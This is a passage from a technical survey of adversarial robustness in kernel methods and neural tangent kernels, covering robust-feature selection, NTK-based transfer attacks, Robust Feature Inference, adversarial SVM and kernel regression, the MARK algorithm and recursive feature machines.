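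Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether removing non-robust features would remove the fragility. They ranked the spectral features by accuracy under the sign attack, with l-infinity budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They then built new kernel machines from only the most robust features, adding them one by one up to about 30. They attacked each new machine both directly and with perturbations computed on the full machine.

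On cars versus planes, the reduced machines gained some robustness, and gained the most with an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, no selection of features gave both reasonable accuracy and robustness. The paper concludes that the robust features of an ordinarily trained model are probably not enough for robust classification, at least in the models tested.

The extended running example shows that selection can remove useful features. Keeping only the two features with large eigenvalues gives an output of 1 at both training examples on the left and 0 at both on the right. If the label at (2, 0.2) was a mistake, the discarded features only fitted that mistake. If the label was correct, those features were useful, and the new machine can no longer separate the two examples on the right. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot use them to determine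 which features are useful.

Another difficulty is that a sum of robust features need not be robust. Suppose three features have the values 3, −1.2 and −1.2 at some input, so their sum, f, is 0.6. A perturbation that lowers each feature by 0.3 changes none of their signs, but it lowers f to −0.3 and flips the prediction. Testing each feature separately would not reveal this. This effect may have contributed to the failure on MNIST, though Tsilivis and Kempe do not investigate the cause.

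### Do the perturbations transfer from the kernel to a network?

The NTK makes an unusual attack possible because its formula requires no trained weights. The attacker uses the network's architecture and labelled training data to compute the kernel regression solution f, then applies the sign attack to f. The attacker doesn't need to query the network or train a substitute.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested it on two-layer networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units, using the same two tasks and budgets. They trained the networks from three random starting points, for 100,000 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.01. To match the theory, they subtracted each network's initial output before measuring.

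The input gradients of the loss for the kernel and the networks pointed in very similar directions throughout training. Perturbations from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as perturbations from the networks' own gradients, and both eventually reduced it to 0 per cent when classifying cars versus planes. The two attacks can't be distinguished by accuracy after that point, so the similarity of the gradients and of the earlier accuracy curves is stronger evidence.

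*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey, reports that these perturbations perform almost as well as projected gradient descent. However, the published comparison is with the one-step sign attack, so it does not show whether the kernel attack also matches a strong multi-step attack on the same networks. The survey names only one other prevalent attack based on the NTK, which poisons the training data and so has a different purpose.

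The transfer test also shows that feature learning isn't necessary for extreme fragility on this task. The networks it tested were in the lazy regime, where features hardly change during training, yet they lost all their accuracy at 8/255. Because the test included no networks outside that regime, it doesn't show whether feature learning makes other networks more fragile.

It also suggests why perturbations transfer between networks. The gradients of networks with different random starting points all lay close to the gradient of their shared kernel, so a perturbation that fooled one would tend to fool the others. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between different architectures by shared non-robust features. They trained five architectures on images perturbed to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations.

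### Networks that leave the lazy regime

Networks in practical use have limited width and train with larger steps, so their kernels change substantially. One can still compute the NTK from the weights at any point in training, but this empirical kernel describes only how the next small training step would change the outputs. Kernel regression with it need not reproduce the trained network, and its spectral features need not sum to the network's prediction. Tsilivis and Kempe also tracked the empirical kernel during adversarial training, and the next section covers that work. They call for broader tests of the transfer attack, and they visualised features only for fairly simple models because the kernel's derivatives take a lot of computation.

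The 2025 and 2026 NTK papers discussed above clarify when the theory applies or prove further results within it, but none tests the spectral features of a network that has left the lazy regime. The closest practical test is Robust Feature Inference (RFI), a method by Singh and colleagues that applies a similar decomposition to the last layer of a trained network.

The layers before the last turn an input x into a list of activations φ(x), and the output for class c is the inner product of φ(x) with a weight vector β_c. This last step is linear, whatever happened in training, so it has an exact decomposition. RFI works as follows:

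1. It computes the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the training images and finds the eigenvectors uᵢ and eigenvalues μᵢ of this matrix.
2. It gives each eigenvector the score μᵢ⟨β_c, uᵢ⟩² for each class c.
3. It keeps the K eigenvectors with the highest scores for each class, with K usually equal to the number of classes.
4. It removes from each weight vector everything outside the directions it has kept.

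The modified network has the same size and speed as the original. The eigenvalues are, up to a factor of n, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix for the kernel ⟨φ(x), φ(z)⟩, so these are the spectral components of a kernel the network has learned.

Singh and colleagues' analysis shows that the score they call a measure of robustness equally measures how much the direction contributes to correct predictions. They derive the score from a lower bound on robustness with two terms, one for this contribution and one for the damage an attack can do. The second term is the same for every choice of K directions, so RFI removes the directions that contribute least to the predictions. The analysis does not show that these directions are the easiest to attack.

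The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under projected gradient descent with an l-infinity budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Training | Clean, original | Clean, with RFI | Attacked, original | Attacked, with RFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 88.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
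| Adversarial | 83.5 | 83.2 | 42.2 | 43.3 |
| TRADES | 81.2 | 80.7 | 51.9 | 53.5 |

The result for ordinary training resembles the failure on MNIST. Removing components lowers clean accuracy by nearly 7 points and leaves the network almost as fragile. In the adversarially trained networks, it slightly lowers clean accuracy and slightly improves robustness.

Other measurements make the size of these gains uncertain. Singh and colleagues also computed perturbations on the networks with RFI and applied them to the original networks. One original network, trained with the Carlini-Wagner loss, kept 40.0 per cent accuracy under perturbations computed on itself but only 3.9 per cent under those computed with RFI. Singh and colleagues infer that RFI yields a stronger adversary than the original network. The first attack therefore overstated the original network's robustness about tenfold, so a difference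 of one or two points between two such measurements is weak evidence.

A test with AutoAttack has a different problem. This suite counts an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so accuracy under the suite cannot exceed accuracy under any one of its attacks run with the same settings. Yet for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with RFI, the reported accuracy is 60.7 per cent under the suite and 60.2 per cent under one of its parts, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack. The reported gain from RFI is 1.2 points under the suite but 0.03 points under the boundary attack alone.

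## What changes in the function when it is trained against perturbations?

Adversarial training replaces the loss on each training example with the highest loss an attacker could cause by perturbing it. For a kernel machine with a penalty on the RKHS norm, training then means finding the f that minimises

Σᵢ max ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where ℓ is the loss and each maximum runs over all perturbations δᵢ within the budget ε. These maxima are hard to find exactly because f is nonlinear in x. They become easy if the attacker can perturb the feature vector Φ(x) directly, and training then amounts to regularisation. Another option is to keep the perturbation in the input space and approximate f by its slope near each example, which adds a new kind of term to the function.

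### Perturbing the feature vector

Suppose the attacker can add any vector d of length at most ρ to Φ(x). As in the norm guarantee, the output changes by at most ρ‖f‖, and it changes most when d is parallel to the weight vector of f. The worst hinge loss is therefore exactly

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ρ‖f‖)

The worst perturbation d has the same direction for every input, apart from its sign. Training against it penalizes a large norm more heavily but does not correct weaknesses near particular examples.

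Xu, Caramanis and Mannor made this link precise in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2009). If an attacker perturbs the training examples in feature space by a total of at most c, the summed hinge loss rises by at most c‖f‖. The attacker reaches this maximum by applying the whole perturbation to one example with y·f(x) ≤ 1, which always exists if no f separates the classes. On such data, the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus c‖f‖. An ordinary SVM penalises (λ/2)‖f‖² instead, but its solution f also solves the robust problem for c = λ‖f‖, so every regularised SVM on such data is already robust to some amount of perturbation in feature space.

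To defend against perturbations of the input, one has to convert the budget. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, use another result from Xu and colleagues for this. For the Gaussian kernel, an input perturbation of l2 length ε moves the feature vector by at most

ρ = √(2 − 2exp(−gε²))

Their method, adv-SVM, gives every example this budget and minimises the worst hinge loss above plus the usual penalty on the squared norm. The formula is from a corrected version of the paper, because the conference proceedings had an error at this step.

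The conversion accounts for every allowed input perturbation but overestimates how much they can change the output. In the running example at g = 0.5, an input budget of 0.5 becomes ρ = 0.485. An attacker in the feature space could lower the output at (0.5, 0.5) by 0.485 × 1.315 = 0.637, from 0.492 to −0.145, but no input within 0.5 of that point has an output below zero.

Training fails altogether when the budget is large enough for ρ to reach 1, which happens at ε = √(0.693/g). Any variation in f then adds at least as much to the worst-case loss as it can remove, so the best solution gives every input the same output. At g = 50, this happens at a budget of 0.12, even though the boundary in the running example is one unit from both training examples. For 28 by 28 images and an l-infinity budget of 8/255, it happens whenever g is above about 0.9.

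The exact solution of adv-SVM also has the same boundary as some ordinary SVM. At the solution, ρ‖f‖ equals a fixed number s, so the loss is a hinge loss with margin 1 + s instead of 1. Dividing f by 1 + s restores the usual margin without moving the boundary, which gives an ordinary SVM with a different norm penalty. Training against equal feature-space budgets therefore can't produce a classifier that an ordinary SVM couldn't.

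Wu and colleagues trained Gaussian SVMs to separate cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and handwritten 0s from 4s, approximating the kernel with 1,024 random features. The table compares the percentage accuracy of an ordinary SVM and adv-SVM. The first two attacks have a budget of 8/255, the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small l2 perturbation, and the black-box attack ZOO estimates the gradient from outputs.

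| Attack | Cars/trucks, ordinary | Cars/trucks, adv-SVM | 0/4, ordinary | 0/4, adv-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 75.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| One-step sign attack | 65.1 | 74.7 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | 63.3 | 66.4 | 97.8 | 99.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 47.3 | 51.8 | 89.4 | 95.5 |
| ZOO | 52.8 | 54.9 | 91.9 | 95.3 |

Training against perturbations lowers clean accuracy only slightly and adds little training time, taking about 19 minutes instead of 18 for cars and trucks. The large gain against the one-step attack on that task is misleading, because a ten-step attack with the same budget still finds many perturbations that the one-step attack misses. The remaining gains are modest. The comparison also lacks an ordinary SVM with a stronger penalty, which could in principle have the same boundary as adv-SVM.

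### A penalty that adapts to the noise

With the squared loss, feature-space training is no longer equivalent to an ordinary penalty. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, study this case for regression, where y is a real number. The attacker again moves the output by up to ρ‖f‖, in whichever direction increases the existing error, so the worst squared error is

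(|y − f(x)| + ρ‖f‖)²

The method minimises the average of this expression over the training set. Expanding the square gives the ordinary squared error, a squared-norm penalty, and a cross term that multiplies the norm by the size of the errors. The solution is the same as in a ridge regression with weighted examples and the penalty

λ = ρ² + ρA/‖f‖

where A is the average absolute error on the training data. Noisy labels increase A and so strengthen the penalty. A rough target function requires a larger norm, which weakens it. In ordinary ridge regression the analyst has to make both adjustments by tuning λ.

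The algorithm alternates between fitting a weighted ridge regression and updating the weights and penalty, because both depend on f. It usually needs only a few rounds. The paper's update formula has its fractions inverted, since both exceed 1 but should sum to 1. The correct weight for an example with error e is 1 + ρ‖f‖/|e|.

Ribeiro and colleagues also prove bounds on the squared error relative to the true function at the training inputs. Let σ be the size of the noise, R the RKHS norm of the true function and n the number of examples. For the Gaussian kernel, choosing ρ proportional to 1/√n gives a bound of order σR/√n. Ridge regression has a bound of the same order if λ is proportional to σ/(R√n), but that requires knowing σ/R. If λ is simply proportional to 1/√n, the bound is of order (σ² + R²)/√n. With σ = 0.1 and R = 1, this is about ten times as large as the other two bounds, ignoring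 constants.

In simulations with smooth and jagged target functions, errors with the default ρ fell with n about as fast as those of ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty. On several regression benchmarks, the default ρ did as well or better.

Whether such training also protects against input perturbations depends on the budget. If every permitted input perturbation moves Φ(x) by at most ρ, the feature-space loss is never below the input-space loss, so minimising it controls both. For the Gaussian kernel, this covers l2 perturbations up to

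√(ln(2/(2 − ρ²))/g)

which is the earlier conversion solved for ε. The published table has ρ in place of ρ², which overstates the protection. At g = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.07 and the printed formula gives 0.23.

The following results are R² scores on the Abalone data, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from body measurements. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the mean.

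| Training | No attack | l2 budget 0.1 | l-infinity budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature space, default ρ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature space, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature space, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input space, l-infinity | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

The default improves robustness without reducing clean performance, while ρ = 0.1 gives the best result under the strongest attack but lowers the clean score by a third.

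The last row is surprising because training directly against l-infinity perturbations barely improved on ridge regression under an l-infinity attack. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. If so, the result is poor because the search didn't find a good solution, and we learn little from it about how robust such a solution would be. The size of the training perturbations is also unclear, since the text gives 0.05 and the table 0.1. As with adv-SVM, a ridge regression with a larger penalty would have been a useful comparison.

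### Perturbing the input

The simplest defence against input perturbations is to add perturbed examples, with their correct labels, to the training set. *Quantum Adversarial Learning for Kernel Methods* (Montalbano and Banchi, 2024) tested this on SVMs with quantum kernels, which encode inputs as quantum states and measure how much two states overlap. Small perturbations fooled these classifiers, but adding a few perturbed examples to the training data made them robust to new attacks.

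A perturbed copy of xᵢ gives f another kernel term, centred at xᵢ + δ. If the copy has the coefficient p and the original has q, together they contribute

(p + q)k(x, xᵢ) + p[k(x, xᵢ + δ) − k(x, xᵢ)]

The bracket is the difference between two kernels with slightly different centres. For small δ, it is approximately the inner product of δ with ∇₂k(x, xᵢ), the gradient of the kernel with respect to its second argument. Augmented training data can therefore add a term to the function that approximates a kernel derivative.

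Yadav and colleagues arrive at exact derivatives by a different route. For a small perturbation, f(x + δ) is approximately f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), δ⟩, so the worst loss is approximately

ℓ(f(x)) + ε·|ℓ′(f(x))|·‖∇f(x)‖*

Here ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The size ‖∇f(x)‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries for an l-infinity budget, and its Euclidean length for an l2 budget. Adversarial training becomes ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient.

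This changes the form of the solution. In an RKHS with a twice differentiable kernel, the slope of f at a training point is an inner product of f with a kernel derivative, just as its value there is an inner product with a kernel. Any part of f that is orthogonal to all these functions changes neither the values nor the slopes at the training points, and only adds to the norm. The best f therefore has the form

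f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢk(x, xᵢ) + Σᵢ ⟨βᵢ, ∇₂k(x, xᵢ)⟩

where each βᵢ is a vector with one entry per input coordinate. For the Gaussian kernel, the new term for example i is 2g·k(x, xᵢ)⟨βᵢ, x − xᵢ⟩. It is zero at xᵢ, positive on one side and negative on the other, so it tilts the function around xᵢ without changing its own example's output. An ordinary Gaussian term can't do this, because it is flat at its centre. The slope at a training point then comes entirely from the other examples, and changing it means changing their coefficients.

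In the running example, f has a slope of −0.271 along the first coordinate at both training examples. Setting β to (0.531, 0) at both examples and increasing the coefficients from ±1 to ±1.166 makes both slopes zero without changing the outputs there. The table shows f from the positive example to the boundary.

| First coordinate (second = 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
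| Original f | 0.865 | 0.753 | 0.558 | 0.297 | 0 |
| With derivative terms | 0.865 | 0.806 | 0.626 | 0.343 | 0 |

A perturbation of 0.25 now lowers the output by 0.06 instead of 0.11. But the boundary hasn't moved, and the slope there has steepened from −1.21 to −1.41. Flattening f at the training points makes small perturbations less effective, which usually helps when examples lie close to the boundary. It does not by itself increase the distance to the boundary, so an evaluator who looks only at gradients near the data may overestimate the gain.

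### The MARK algorithm

For the logistic loss, |ℓ′(f(x))| is 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))). The penalty multiplies this factor by the size of the gradient, and the product is not convex in f. Yadav and colleagues therefore replace the factor with its upper limit, 1. With two classes and an l-infinity budget, the objective becomes

Σᵢ [log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁] + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. This problem is convex, so it has no local minima that are worse than the best solution.

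The replacement is crude for examples that the machine classifies confidently. At y·f(x) = 3 the true factor is 0.047, so the objective penalises the slope there about 21 times as heavily as it would under the linearised attack. The objective also leaves out curvature, so a low value doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss at ordinary perturbation budgets.

The algorithm, which its authors call MARK, stores a perturbation δᵢ for each training example. In each step, it takes a random batch of examples and updates three quantities:

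1. It changes each aᵢ to reduce the error on xᵢ.
2. It subtracts a multiple of δᵢ from βᵢ, which tilts f against the perturbation.
3. It moves δᵢ along the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) and clips each coordinate to between −ε and ε.

So βᵢ accumulates past perturbations with the opposite sign. In the running example, the slopes at the training points are negative, the perturbations become negative too, and β becomes positive, as in the solution above. The printed updates omit the shrinkage that the norm penalty should cause, although the paper's convergence guarantee requires a positive penalty.

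With ten classes, each example needs a separate tilt for every class output, which makes 471 million coefficients for 60,000 images of 784 pixels. Yadav and colleagues prove that the linearised problem has a solution in which all the tilts at an example share one direction in input space and differ only by a factor for each class. This reduces the number of coefficients to about 48 million. But the set of functions with this form is not convex, because adding two of them usually gives tilts in more than one direction.

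The multiclass version is therefore trained without the restriction for an epoch or two, and then the coefficients are projected approximately back onto it. At each image, it penalises the class output with the largest sum of absolute slopes, with a weight of 2ε. This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best function.

Yadav and colleagues report that MARK made Gaussian logistic regression more robust, and the resulting model ranked first in their image-by-image comparison. On FashionMNIST, this model had the lowest clean accuracy of all those they tested. Training it on ten classes took about 24 hours, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary logistic regression.

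The comparison with ordinary logistic regression doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient penalty, because the two models were tuned differently and only MARK's tuning included an explicit choice of norm penalty. Checking for gradient masking is especially important because MARK reduces the same slopes that gradient attacks follow. SPSA was weaker than projected gradient descent on this model too, but flat outputs also hinder SPSA. Perturbations computed on the ordinary model and applied to MARK would be a better test.

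MARK needs a kernel and a loss that are both twice differentiable, so it can't train Laplacian machines, which were among the most robust without adversarial training, or SVMs with the hinge loss.

### Kernels that change during training

In all these methods the kernel stays fixed. A recursive feature machine (RFM) changes the kernel, though its training does not involve attacks. After fitting f, it computes the average gradient outer product (AGOP), the matrix M obtained by averaging ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ over the training examples. It then replaces the squared distance ‖x − z‖² in the kernel with (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), refits f, and repeats.

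In the running example, the gradient is (−0.271, 0) at both training points. The only nonzero entry of the AGOP is therefore 0.073, for the first coordinate, and the new kernel correctly ignores the second coordinate, which does not affect the class. This also makes attacks slightly easier, because every gradient now lies along the shortest path to the boundary.

On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, feature learning improved accuracy but reduced robustness to larger perturbations. Yadav and colleagues started from the same Gaussian kernel and measured the following percentages.

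| l-infinity budget | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernel | 62.6 | 53.9 | 46.0 | 34.4 |
| RFM | 82.5 | 56.6 | 36.1 | 21.3 |

The RFM learns which directions help on unperturbed data, and nothing in its update discourages directions that are easy to attack.

Adversarial training of a neural network does put such pressure on the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the empirical NTK, computed from the current weights, while training networks of ordinary width. They separated the kernel's growth from its rotation, a change in the relative sizes of its Gram matrix entries. Multiplying every entry by the same number leaves unpenalised kernel regression unchanged, so only rotation can change the function that such a regression would fit.

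Under adversarial training, the kernel rotated early and then settled into the lazy regime, where it hardly changes, sooner than under ordinary training. It also grew less, and its 20 largest eigenvalues made up more of the total weight. In ordinary networks, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be the robust ones. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both creates new robust features and gives robust features more weight. This would explain why selecting the robust features of an ordinary kernel was not enough in their earlier test. However, the measurements show only that the change in the kernel accompanies robustness, not that the new kernel causes it.

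In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues froze the kernel of an adversarially trained network and then continued training. The resulting classifier was robust even when this later training used only unperturbed images. Since the final coefficients were learned by ordinary training, some of the robustness must come from which images the kernel treats as similar.

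Adversarial training on top of a fixed kernel reached 76.1 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 4/255, half the 8/255 common in tests on that dataset. The attack was projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack might lower the figure. The result still shows that a model that starts from a suitable kernel can reach substantial measured robustness on colour photographs without changing its features in the final stage of training.
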